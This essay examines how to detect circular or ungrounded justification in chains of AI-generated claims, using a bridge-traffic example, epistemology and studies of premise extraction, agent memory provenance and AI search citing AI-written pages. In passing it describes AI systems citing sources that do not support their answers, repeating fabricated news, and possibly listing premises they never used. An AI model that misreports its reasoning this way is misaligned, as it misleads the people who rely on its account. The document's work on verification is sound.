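# Checking chains of AI-generated reasons for circularity

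## What circular justification is and why generated claims make it hard to see

A justification is circular when it depends, directly or through other claims, on the claim it is meant to support. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about whether circular support can ever justify a claim. The question now matters in practice for AI systems that reason in many steps, search, keep notes and consult other models. These systems write long chains of claims, each given as a reason for the next, and people act on the last one.

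Suppose a town council asks an AI research assistant for a report on an old road bridge. The report states that the bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day and cites a summary of the background material. The summary gives the same figure and cites a note in the assistant's memory. The assistant wrote that note a week earlier from a draft of the same report. A reader who follows any one of these links finds the same figure in the source, even though nobody counted any vehicles.

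A *claim* is a statement the system asserts that can be true or false. The example has three, one each in the report, the summary and the note. A *justification* is a set of claims that the system offers together as sufficient support for another claim. The set may contain one claim, as when the report cites the summary, or several. A recommendation to add a lane, for example, would need both the traffic figure and the capacity of the existing lanes. A claim may also have more than one justification. If the council owned a roadside counter and the report also cited its log, the 9,000 figure would have a second justification and could remain justified without the first. The *justification graph* is the network of claims and the justifications that connect them. A *starting point* is a claim that the checker accepts without support from other claims in the graph, such as a measurement or a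 tool's output. The counter's log would be one. A *cycle* is a path of support links that leads from a claim back to itself, such as the path from the report to the summary to the note and back to the report.

A plain log of what the assistant wrote, and when, contains no cycle, because each document drew on an older one. The final report came from the summary, the summary from the note, and the note from the draft, whose figure had no clear source. The cycle appears only when somebody treats the figure in the draft and the figure in the final report as the same claim. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a memory for AI agents in which stored items never change and each new item records what it came from, and it defines the resulting graph as free of cycles. In such a record, the bridge figure would appear as a finite chain that ends in a guess. A checker therefore has to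 look for both cycles and chains that end in a guess.

### Where support can end

The dispute over loops is part of the regress problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces it with a man who says that Fred will die soon because Fred has cancer, and who admits under questioning that the cancer is only a hunch. The hunch gives him no reason to expect the death. In general, a belief in P on the basis of E has justification only if the belief in E has it too. But then E needs a reason, and so does that reason. Either the chain stops at something that needs no further reason, or it runs on forever, or it comes back to a claim already in it. (A sceptic would say that none of these helps and that nobody has justification for anything.)

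Foundationalists hold that every chain of reasons ends in beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs. They reject loops because inferring P from itself is unnecessary if P is already justified and cannot justify P if it isn't. A foundationalist would ask a checker to list the permitted starting points and trace a route from them to every claim. Beliefs that cannot be mistaken are too few to support much else, but if the list includes fallible beliefs, somebody has to say which ones and why.

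In the crude form of coherentism, A supports B, B supports C and C supports A, as in the bridge report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the usual objection, that someone challenged to defend A cannot cite C while C is still in doubt. The serious form, which Laurence BonJour set out in 1985, denies that support runs in a line. Justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, because of how well they fit together, and a single belief has it only as a member of the system. A coherentist would therefore ask a checker to score the whole set on its consistency, the number and strength of the inferential links between its parts, and the number of anomalies it leaves unexplained. On BonJour's criteria, more links mean more coherence, so the links that a cycle detector flags might count in the bridge report's favour.

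Infinitists accept the endless chain of reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they hold that no reason for a claim may be that claim itself, or a conjunction that includes it, and that no reason is good enough without a further reason. Like a foundationalist, an infinitist would want a checker to ban cycles, but would also want it to treat no starting point as final. Infinitists grant that every chain anyone actually cites comes to an end, but they hold that someone may fairly challenge the last reason, and that a further reason must then be given. For the roadside counter, this would mean providing a calibration certificate on request, and then some grounds for trusting the certificate.

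The philosopher Susan Haack rejects the choice between foundations and coherence. Writing in Partisan Review (1995), she compared evidence to a crossword puzzle, in which the clues stand for experience and the completed entries that cross stand for a person's other beliefs. Crossing entries can safely support one another because the clues constrain them too. In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) says that how justified a belief is depends on three things: how favourable the evidence is, how secure the reasons are independently of the belief itself, and how comprehensive the evidence is. The bridge report fails on independent security because, without the report's figure, the summary is supported only by the note, and the note is supported only by that figure. A checker based on Haack's model would allow cycles and look for reasons that still have support when the claim they justify is set aside.

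A ban on cycles is therefore a choice, and a coherentist may dispute it. She could fairly say that three repetitions of one number are hardly a system of beliefs, and that a large body of claims about the bridge, its width, the neighbouring roads and the town's population would be hard to keep consistent if the traffic figure were badly wrong. The standard reply, the isolation objection, is that agreement within a system doesn't show that it matches anything outside, and that any coherent system could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. Most coherentists have responded by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour later gave up coherentism, and Haack welcomes the concession in her reply.

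The isolation objection seems stronger for generated chains than for human belief, because a language model can easily produce consistent text on almost any subject. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports that a language model produced internally consistent reasoning chains in a setting where little could be observed, but only 41% of its hypotheses matched reality. That figure comes from one setting, and the paper also argues that grounding in observation does not guarantee success. Still, it gives some reason to treat a loop as unjustified until shown otherwise. A workable compromise is to require well-founded support, meaning support that can be built from starting points in finitely many steps without using the claim itself. This rule accepts a loop when its members also have adequate support from outside it.

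### Four senses of "circular"

People who write about AI systems use "circular" for several different faults, and a tool that detects one may miss the others. In the bridge report, a claim's support leads back to the claim itself, which appears as a cycle in the justification graph. An argument can also beg the question, meaning that a premise already contains the conclusion, either openly or in other words. This can happen even when the graph has no cycle.

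Needlessly repeating an earlier step is different from circular justification. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and catalogued 36 ways in which AI agents' workflows go wrong. Its class of "circular or invalid reasoning" includes agents that fall back on earlier assumptions without new evidence, agents that keep asking for the same information, and agents that derive again what they had already established. Falling back on an assumption may well weaken the support for a conclusion. Asking for the same information again wastes time, and a second derivation from good premises leaves the conclusion as well supported as it was. A detector that looks for repeated steps in an agent's log would flag all three, and it could also pass the bridge report, where no step repeats.

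*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reducing repetition can leave agents with less evidence. In its experiment, language-model agents explored graphs of evidence whose content stayed fixed while the researchers varied the number of paths to a claim and the origins of the evidence. Redundant paths raised the share of repeated walks in every agent tested without extra training, though the effect on the agents' judgments differed between models. Training agents to attend to provenance (the record of where a claim came from) reduced repetition and improved accuracy on synthetic problems, but the trained agents reached fewer distinct sources and became less accurate on scientific claims.

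The word "circular" also describes text that repeats without end. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) study this generation failure in reasoning models.

Philosophers call a related fault epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines it as defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. An assistant would do this if it concluded that its memory was accurate because its stored notes recorded many successes and few errors. No note has to include the claim that the memory is accurate, so the graph would show no cycle. William Alston argued that people have no other way to defend perception, memory or reasoning. But an AI system's operators can usually check its memory another way, by comparing its notes with records it did not write.

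### Generated and observed claims

A roadside counter reads 9,000 because that many vehicles crossed a sensor, and the assistant's reasoning could not have changed the count. The counter may be faulty, but its errors do not depend on the conclusion the assistant is building. When a language model writes that the bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day, the sentence comes from the model's training and the text in its context. The sentence may be correct, but if the context includes last week's draft, that draft is one of the sentence's causes, and agreement between the two is not evidence about traffic.

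The model that wrote the note may also have written the reason. It may have supplied the link too, since a citation is itself a claim that one thing supports another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through AI agents, distinguishes a source that an agent has cited from one that someone has assessed and found to support the claim. Even assessing every link this way would not protect the council, because checking links one at a time cannot show whether the chain circles back. An assessor who opened the summary would find the figure there and approve the link, then approve the next one for the same reason.

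Philosophers disagree about whether a person who believes P on the basis of E needs a justified belief that E makes P probable, as well as a justified belief in E. Many think this extra requirement is too demanding for ordinary believers. It is harder to drop when one AI system generates the claim, the reason and the link between them, because the link is then another generated claim and could be wrong in the same direction as the others.

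Ordinary agent software tends to blur the line between observations and generated claims. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent with a "risk expert" tool that passes the agent's task to a second language model. The reply enters the agent's working text as a tool result, under the same heading as the answer to a database query, and the agent then treats the second model's opinion as an observation. The paper proposes sorting tools into observers, which read the state of the world; computations, which transform observations by fixed rules; and generators, which produce new statements. Under this scheme, a generator's output never counts as an observation, however it reaches the agent.

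Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a theorem that circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions: the software treats agent and tool outputs as interchangeable, it accepts every tool result as an observation, and generated statements can affect the standing it gives other statements. A model's claim goes into a tool, the software accepts the reply as an observation, and that observation raises the claim's standing. The paper reports no experiments, and the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the result doesn't apply to software that excludes generators' outputs from its observations. The word "circular" is also a stretch, because a second model's reply is a different claim from the first model's, and the second model may know something the first does not. The narrower claim that passage through a tool adds no evidence by itself seems right.

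Memory has the same effect over a longer period. In an example from He and Yu, an agent reads in an untrusted document that the user prefers to make data public. Routine memory cleanup condenses this claim into the user's profile. In a later session, the agent retrieves the profile and tells the user that they asked for publication. Each round of retrieval and summary can add another record that appears to confirm the others. He and Yu propose counting origins instead. Two items are independent only if each traces back to at least one accepted source and they share no such source. The summary and the note about the bridge fail this test because neither has an accepted source.

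He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The rules let none of the 19 unsafe statements through unqualified and kept all five properly supported ones. A simpler rule based on source tags released 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. These results are mildly encouraging about typed records and rather discouraging about source tags, but the cases test whether the program follows its own rules. The program did not walk a full provenance graph, and the test used no language model or retrieval system.

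He and Yu distinguish support from truth, and a checker should too. A well-supported claim can be false, and the bridge may really carry 9,000 vehicles a day even if that claim rests only on itself.

A checker has to start by establishing the links in such a chain, because the bridge report looks sound until somebody finds that the note came from the draft. The checker then has to vet the starting points, since accepting the note as an observation ends the path there and hides the cycle. Searching the graph for loops is worthwhile only after these two steps, and it is the most mechanical part of the work. The checker then judges each loop, which may do no damage if a working traffic counter also supports the claim. Finally, the checker tests for faults that no graph can show, such as a premise that restates the conclusion in other words, or a written reason that played no part in producing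 the answer.

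## Recovering the claims and the links between them

Finding the links in the bridge report requires dividing the text into claims and recording which claims support which. The assistant can name its premises as it writes, a second model can extract them from the finished text, or the software that runs the assistant can log what the assistant read at each step. Researchers have mostly tested the first two methods on mathematics problems, where it is fairly clear what follows from what.

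### Asking the model to name its premises

Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, ask a model to write each step of a solution in three parts. The model first explains the inference, then lists the numbers of the earlier steps it uses, and then states one conclusion. One of their examples starts from the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k, which is step 1. In step 4 the model explains that a logarithm needs a positive argument, lists step 1 as the only premise, and concludes that x is greater than 1. A program can then read the graph from the step numbers. (The DAG in the name stands for directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that contains no cycle.)

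Zhang and colleagues use the graph to distinguish sound derivations from searches that happened to reach the right answer. They call a solution logically closed if every step except the final answer supports at least one later step, and perfect if its answer is also right. Five models wrote 32 solutions to each problem from three 2025 competitions. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 52.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions had the right answer and 17.0% were perfect, compared with 26.5% and 16.8% for GPT-4.1. Across the five models, the share of perfect solutions ranged only from 15.8% to 20.9%, so much of the difference in right answers seems to come from trying more routes.

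Logical closure does not rule out circularity. Every claim in a loop supports the next one, so a loop with one link to the final answer would count as closed.

The format doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, at least in mathematics. GPT-4.1 solved 26.5% of the problems in it and 25.7% in ordinary step-by-step prose, and its solutions averaged 17.8 steps in the format and 40.3 in prose. But the graph can contain only the premises that the model listed. Some versions of the prompt also tell the model that every step except the last must be cited by a later step, and a model could comply by listing premises it had not used. Whether the listed premises match what happened inside the model is a separate question. The format also can't be applied to text that already exists, such as last week's note about the bridge.

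### Extracting the premises afterwards

A second model can look for the links between claims in any text. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps a reader needs to verify it. They tried two ways of finding that set. In the first, a model sees the problem, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the second, the model takes one pair of steps at a time and judges whether the earlier step is a premise of the later one. A 50-step solution takes about 50 queries the first way and 1,225 the second.

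The table shows results for the first way as percentages. Precision is the share of listed premises that are correct, and recall is the share of correct premises that the model listed. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 94 | 69 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 98 | 70 | 97 |
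| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 95 | 73 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 89 | 51 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 | 64 | 56 | 60 |

The larger models found about nine in ten premises or more, but on the harder problems roughly three in ten of the premises they listed were wrong. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The reference answers also came from a model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two authors checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the premises in four, usually because o1-preview had listed an extra step. The precision figures therefore partly measure how well the models agreed with o1-preview.

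Asking about one pair at a time did not clearly help. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's recall rose from 94% to 99%, but its precision fell from 89% to 75%. On solutions with planted errors, both recall and precision fell. The model often listed a premise of a premise as a direct one. This mistake is harmless when searching for cycles, because if A supports B and B supports C, an extra link from A to C can't create a cycle unless one already runs through B.

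Mukherjee and colleagues extracted the links to find errors. When GPT-4o judged each GSM8K step against its extracted premises, instead of against everything written so far, its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. The gain was largest for steps that follow correctly from a wrong premise. In GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o caught 13.2% of these steps when it had the full text and 44.9% when it had only the premises. An extra premise does little harm in this task, and Mukherjee and colleagues treat recall as the measure that matters. A circularity checker needs precision as well as recall, because a missing link can hide a loop and an extra link can help create a false one.

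A plain list of premises also doesn't show whether a claim needs all of them. If the summary and a roadside counter's log each justified the traffic figure separately, the list would be the same as if the figure needed both. A checker that read it that way would wrongly conclude that the figure depends on the summary, and therefore on itself, so the extractor has to return sets of premises and mark which sets are alternatives.

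*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats every premise as necessary, which suits the mathematics it checks. It splits a solution into single statements, each of which is a fact from the problem, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and links each statement to its premises. A program sorts the statements so that each comes after its premises (a topological sort), and a language model then judges them one by one. A statement passes only if all its premises have passed and the model accepts the inference, and the check stops at the first failure.

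In one of their worked examples, snowshoes for six sled dogs cost $12 a pair. The steps of the solution are that six dogs with four legs each have 24 legs, that they therefore need 24 pairs, and that the cost is $288. In the graph, the number of legs depends on the number of dogs and the legs per dog, the number of pairs depends on the number of legs, and the cost depends on the number of pairs and the price. The graph has no structural fault, but the answer is wrong because 24 legs need only 12 pairs.

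Checking statement by statement works very well when the links are known. In one test, a program added neighbouring numbers in a row, then added the neighbouring sums, and so on until one number remained. In about half the cases it also changed one digit. For rows of eight numbers, which take 28 additions, the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.1 when it checked each addition separately and 49.5 when it read the whole calculation at once. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct solutions that the model passed and the percentage of faulty solutions in which it found the first error.

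For ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as one unit and gave the model all the earlier paragraphs as premises, instead of trying to recover the links. They argue that extracting a minimal set of premises is fragile when the writing is loose. They tested this on ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions in which people have marked the first error. Qwen2.5-32B's score on the Olympiad problems rose from 35.9 to 65.2, but it also rejected more of the correct solutions (20.1%, up from 10.0%). On the MATH problems it scored 72.7, compared with 66.5 for the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, a figure Fang and colleagues took from a public rebuttal and did not reproduce. This is decent evidence that a rough graph is good enough for finding errors, but this one is useless for finding circularity, because it links every paragraph to all the earlier ones and so records only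 their order.

### Logging what each step read

Neither method is likely to recover the link that matters most in the bridge report. The assistant wrote the note from a draft, and if the note does not mention the draft, readers cannot tell. A log would show the link if the software had recorded which files the assistant opened before writing the note. Logging needs no language model and should make few mistakes about what it records, but a developer has to build it in before the work starts.

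A log records what the assistant opened, which may be far more than it used. If the assistant opened thirty notes before writing the summary, the log shows thirty possible premises for it. The log does not show links between the steps of a single reply, because the model wrote them all in one go. It also does not cover what the model learned in training. Logging therefore seems most useful when combined with extraction. A checker can question an extracted link to a file that the assistant never opened, and can ask the second model again about an opened file that has no link. Records of retrieved documents also help show where a chain starts.

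### Why a graph of steps has no cycles

A language model writes from left to right, and these methods of naming and extracting premises link a step only to earlier steps. Mukherjee and colleagues define premises that way. Zhang and colleagues assume that the graph has no cycles, and their extraction prompts require every listed premise to have a lower number than the step. This ordering alone keeps cycles out of the graph, however circular the argument is, just as it would in a dated log of the bridge report. The absence of cycles therefore doesn't show that no statement depends on itself, although Fang and colleagues present it as a guarantee of this.

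Suppose the assistant writes this about the bridge:

1. The bridge is too narrow for its traffic.
2. Queues therefore form on it at rush hour.
3. Because of the queues, people who drive across it arrive late for work.
4. Local employers therefore lose working hours to the bridge.
5. A crossing that costs employers so much time clearly lacks room for the vehicles that use it.

Nobody has observed a queue. Steps 2 to 4 are predictions from step 1, but they also serve as the evidence for it in step 5. An extractor would link 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 in a straight line. The loop appears only if the checker merges steps 1 and 5 as the same claim. The merged claim then supports step 2 and is supported by step 4.

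Merging two steps creates a cycle when a path of links already leads from one to the other. Two merges can also create a cycle that neither creates alone. Suppose a text argues that the bridge is narrow and so queues form, and three pages later argues that queues form and so the bridge is narrow. If no link joins the two passages, a checker has to merge both pairs of claims before the cycle appears. It should therefore finish merging before it searches for cycles.

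A checker that fails to merge steps 1 and 5 may still catch the fault, since step 1 has no support and might not qualify as a starting point. The extraction format can prevent this. In the extraction prompts of Zhang and colleagues, an entry without premises means the step comes from the problem statement. An extractor that found no support for step 1 would have to record it the same way, so the unsupported assumption would look like a given fact.

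The rule that premises come first also causes errors in texts that open with their conclusions, as many reports do. If a report recommends widening a bridge in its first paragraph and gives the reasons on page two, the extractor has to drop the links from those reasons to the recommendation or reverse them. Without the rule, it could record these links correctly, but it would also record some false links from later claims to earlier ones.

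### Deciding when two steps make the same claim

*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) merges restated steps, although its aim is to measure wasted reasoning. A program splits a chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer) at line breaks. GPT-5 then joins fragments, divides steps that do more than one thing, and labels each step by its function, such as inference, verification, correction or repetition. If any steps are labelled as repetition, GPT-5 looks for steps with the same meaning. The program gives those steps a single identifier and adds a link from the merged step to itself.

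The other links in this graph do not represent support. A forward link joins each step to the next one in the text. If a step checks, corrects or departs from an earlier one, a backward link joins it to that earlier step, and shortcut links skip any steps this makes unnecessary. A cycle in the graph may therefore mean only that the model checked its work. The program then finds the shortest forward path to a correct answer that GPT-5 accepts as sufficient and counts every step off that path as redundant. Li and colleagues ran 21 models on 896 problems, and the redundant share ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max.

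Two details of the merging would probably make it miss circular arguments. First, it runs only on texts with steps labelled as repetition, and GPT-5 might well label step 5 of the bridge argument as an inference. Second, the prompt includes the guidance that a step which produces a new intermediate result is probably not redundant, and in a circular argument the old premise appears as if it were a new result. Li and colleagues ran the pipeline three times to test its stability. The labels agreed well (a score of 92.1%), but GPT-5 could make the same mistake in all three runs.

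A circularity checker needs its own test for when to merge two claims. The test that takes the least computation compares wording, either by counting shared words or by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. Steps 1 and 5 share only "the" and "for", so counting shared words would not merge them. Numerical representations should do better on rewordings, but a test of this kind can also merge "the bridge is too narrow" with "the bridge is not too narrow", which share nearly all their words.

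Another test is whether each claim entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. This separates a claim from its negation, and it separates "9,000 vehicles a day" from "more than 5,000 vehicles a day", because the entailment runs only one way. Applied strictly, however, the test merges too much. The equations x + 2 = 5 and x = 3 entail each other, as do neighbouring lines in many sound derivations. The test would collapse such a derivation into a single claim that supports itself. It therefore has to be whether the two sentences mean the same thing without any calculation in between, and what counts as calculation is a matter of judgement. Even then, the test would not merge a conclusion with a stronger premise that contains it.

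The checker can also ask a model whether two steps make the same claim. The model can use the context, for example to work out that "a crossing" means the bridge or that two traffic figures come from different years. But its answers may vary from run to run, and a model that wrote the restatement as a new point may also judge it to be new. Asking about every pair in a 50-step text takes 1,225 queries, and a two-way entailment test takes twice as many judgements. It seems sensible to use wording to pick out candidate pairs and a model to judge them, but steps 1 and 5 might never be picked out as a pair.

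Merging too few claims hides loops, but merging too many creates false loops and can also hide real ones. Suppose a counter on a neighbouring road also reads 9,000. If the checker merges the claim about that road with the claim about the bridge, the bridge figure will appear to rest on a measurement of the bridge that nobody made, and the checker will pass it. One workable procedure is to merge generously and then have a person reread the merges that a verdict depends on, whether the verdict is a loop or a pass.

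### How extraction errors add up

A search can find a loop only if the extractor recovers every link in it. Suppose an extractor recovers each link with probability 0.9, which is about GPT-4o's recall on MATH, and that its errors are independent. It would then recover all four links in the five-step argument with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If the checker merges steps 1 and 5 with probability 0.8, the chance of finding the loop falls to 0.52. For a loop of ten links, it would be 0.28. With the 97% recall that Llama 3.1 70B reached on MATH, the checker would find the four-link loop 71% of the time, and with Qwen 2.5 7B's 60%, about 10% of the time.

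In practice, an extractor's errors are probably not independent. It may find every link in a clear text and miss several in a vague one. For the same average recall, it would then recover more complete loops than if its errors were independent. But it would miss links mostly in vague texts, where circular arguments may be most common.

False links also add up. Fifty steps form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2). If the extractor is allowed to link backwards and does so wrongly for 0.1% of pairs, it will add an average of 1.2 false backward links per text, and about 71% of texts will have at least one. A false link from step 30 back to step 12 completes a loop only if a path already leads from 12 to 30. Such a path always exists in a text that forms a single chain, but often doesn't in one with many separate branches. Banning backward links prevents these errors but not false merges, which accumulate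 in the same way.

False alarms could easily outnumber the real loops. Suppose that 5 texts in 100 contain a four-link loop, and that every false backward link completes a loop. The checker would find two or three of the five real loops and report false ones in about 67 of the other 95 texts.

Running the extraction and merging twice, and keeping everything either run finds, would reduce the misses. If the two runs made independent errors, the chance of recovering each link would rise to 0.99 and the chance of making the merge to 0.96, so the checker would find the four-link loop 92% of the time. But the expected number of false backward links would double to about 2.4. Two runs of the same model are unlikely to make independent errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Two different models would probably help more.

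Models disagree about which links a solution contains. Zhang and colleagues had three models extract the links from the same ordinary-prose solutions by GPT-4.1, to rule out bias when a model extracts links from its own work. The share of solutions that counted as perfect reasoning was 10.4% with GPT-4.1's own links, 7.8% with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.7% with those of o4-mini. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on a looser score that averages over different tolerances for stray steps, and this score barely moved (24.7% to 23.8%). For circularity the strict figure seems the better guide, because one missing link can change whether an argument counts as circular, just as it can change whether a solution counts as perfect. Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand ten solutions that were closed only under GPT-4.1's own links, and were surprised to find those links better than the outside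 models' links. Using an extractor that is independent of the model that wrote the argument may therefore make the links less accurate.

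## Deciding what may count as a starting point

Some claims in the checker's graph will have no links leading into them. The checker must either accept these claims as starting points or treat them as unsupported. A wrong choice can ruin the check even when the graph contains no cycle.

Search Engine Journal describes a case from September 2025. Lily Ray, who writes about search engines, asked the AI search service Perplexity for the latest news in her field. The answer described a Google update called "Perspective", which Google had never released. Perplexity cited posts on two marketing agencies' blogs, where AI systems had invented the update and written it up as news. The answer's only fault is that a model made up the first premise. Its graph is two short chains with no loop, so a circularity check would pass it. A checker that opened the posts would also approve the links, because both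 posts do describe the update.

People can make up first premises too. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that never took place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not.

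### Grading the candidates

A good starting point is one that the system's own writing could not have influenced and that someone can test without relying on the system. The list below runs from the strongest candidates to the weakest and gives the check each one needs.

1. A measurement, such as the roadside counter's log. The checker should confirm where and when the counter was running and whether it is as accurate as its maker claims. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends comparing a sensor's errors with the errors that its stated accuracy predicts. If the counter has a stated error of 200 vehicles a day and careful hand counts keep differing from it by 600, the squared ratio is 9, when it should average about 1.

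2. The output of a tool. Under Romanchuk and Bondar's scheme, a database reading is an observation and a second language model's opinion is not. A calculation is only as good as its inputs. If the assistant multiplies its guess of 9,000 vehicles a day by 365, the calculator returns 3,285,000 a year, and that figure still rests on the guess. The checker should therefore link a computed result to its inputs instead of accepting it as a starting point. A search tool's output shows only that a page contains certain words, and whether the words are true is a separate claim.

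3. A document that a person wrote on a known date. A traffic survey from 2019 cannot have copied last week's draft. The checker should confirm the date from something the author doesn't control, such as a web archive, and ask how the author knew. Dates also expose bad citations. Search Engine Journal gives an example from Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's chatbot Grok writes. Its entry on the singer Feist stated that her father had died in May 2021, and cited a magazine article from 2017.

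4. A web page of unknown authorship. The checker should look for the place where the page got the claim and grade that instead. If it finds none, it has learned only that the page exists. It also has to open the page. In an analysis that the company Oumi carried out for the New York Times, AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 answered 91% of factual questions correctly, but for 56% of the correct answers the cited source did not support the answer.

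5. What the model remembers from training. A model can't attribute such an answer to a particular document, as Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, point out. The answer may well be right. But the checker has nothing to inspect, so it should treat the claim as a lead until it finds an outside source.

How far down the list to go depends on what is at stake. Someone settling a pub quiz could reasonably accept the fifth kind. A council about to pay for a wider bridge should probably accept only the first three, and should see which kind each conclusion rests on.

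### Generated text on the web

Pages of unknown authorship are harder to use as starting points than they were a few years ago, because AI systems write a growing share of them. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on almost half a million English-language pages. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. In samples from earlier in the year, the share was around 10% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so it probably flags roughly 1% of human-written pages by mistake.

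Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the July figure was 35%. According to the Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random selection, so the figure may not hold for undated pages. Bestvater and colleagues also warn that detectors misclassify individual documents, which makes a detector much better at estimating shares than at vetting one source.

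AI search services appear to use a good deal of this material. Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for their test questions, many of which compared products or businesses. Using a different detector, they classified 38.9% of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

Grokipedia is the best-documented single source of this kind. In January 2026 the technology site The Verge reported that ChatGPT was citing it, as were AI services from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* repeats The Verge's main figures, which came from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data to marketers. Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, and English-language Wikipedia appeared in around 2.9 million. A second firm, Profound,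 found that Grokipedia made up only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations, but that hardly explains a gap of about a hundredfold, so the two firms' prompts probably differed a great deal.

*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), a later study from Ahrefs, reports 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across AI services and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. It also compares 10,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. In 83% of the pairs, the two articles were closer in meaning than a Grokipedia article is, on average, to a random Wikipedia article. Articles on the same subject will always resemble each other somewhat, but Search Engine Journal reports that Grokipedia copied some of its articles from Wikipedia.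 A checker that finds a claim in both should therefore not count them as two sources.

Where the two differ, Grokipedia is the one to doubt. PolitiFact found that the material Grokipedia adds is often misleading or lacks citations. Its errors may also go uncorrected for a long time. In August 2026, Lawfare examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages with suggested corrections and found that Grokipedia had not accepted or rejected any of the suggestions in the previous three months. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, does credit it with finding facts in obscure parts of the web, so it could be useful for locating a source, provided that the checker then opens the source.

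### What happens when a model retrieves its own writing

When ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, one company's model is relying on another's. Druck and Smith tested a more direct case, where a model finds its own earlier answers through search. (The "RAG" in their title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) They collected 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for them. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of reference documents. They then removed the citations from one or more of the answers, had the model expand those answers into online articles, and made the articles available as references in the next round.

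Druck and Smith ran three kinds of simulation. In Replace All, over 10 rounds, the model's own articles replaced every reference after each round. In Replace One, over 20 rounds, one article replaced one reference each round. In Search, over 30 rounds, the program added one article per round to a pool that still held the original pages, and a search tool chose the ten most relevant passages. Druck and Smith consider Search the most realistic.

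A round counted as collapsed if all ten answers were effectively the same. Questions that compare named things, such as the best video games of all time, met this test if every answer listed exactly the same names. Open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, met it if GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other. The table shows the percentage of questions that had collapsed in the first round, when the model had only the original pages, and in the last round. The model is GPT-5.2 Chat, with 101 comparison questions and 57 open ones.

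| Simulation | Comparison, first round | Comparison, last round | Open, first round | Open, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3.0 | 88.1 | 29.8 | 91.2 |
| Replace One | 3.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 | 94.7 |
| Search | 2.0 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 75.4 |

The effect also occurred in models from companies other than OpenAI. In Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro collapsed on 80.0% of comparison questions and 68.9% of open ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 91.7% and 97.8%. Across all three model families, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 126 had collapsed in the first round, so the model's own articles can't explain all of the collapses. But when Druck and Smith added no such articles, the answers kept varying as usual.

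A single article by the model was often enough to cause collapse. After one round of Replace One, when the model's article made up 10% to 20% of the references, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when the model's articles had replaced every reference.

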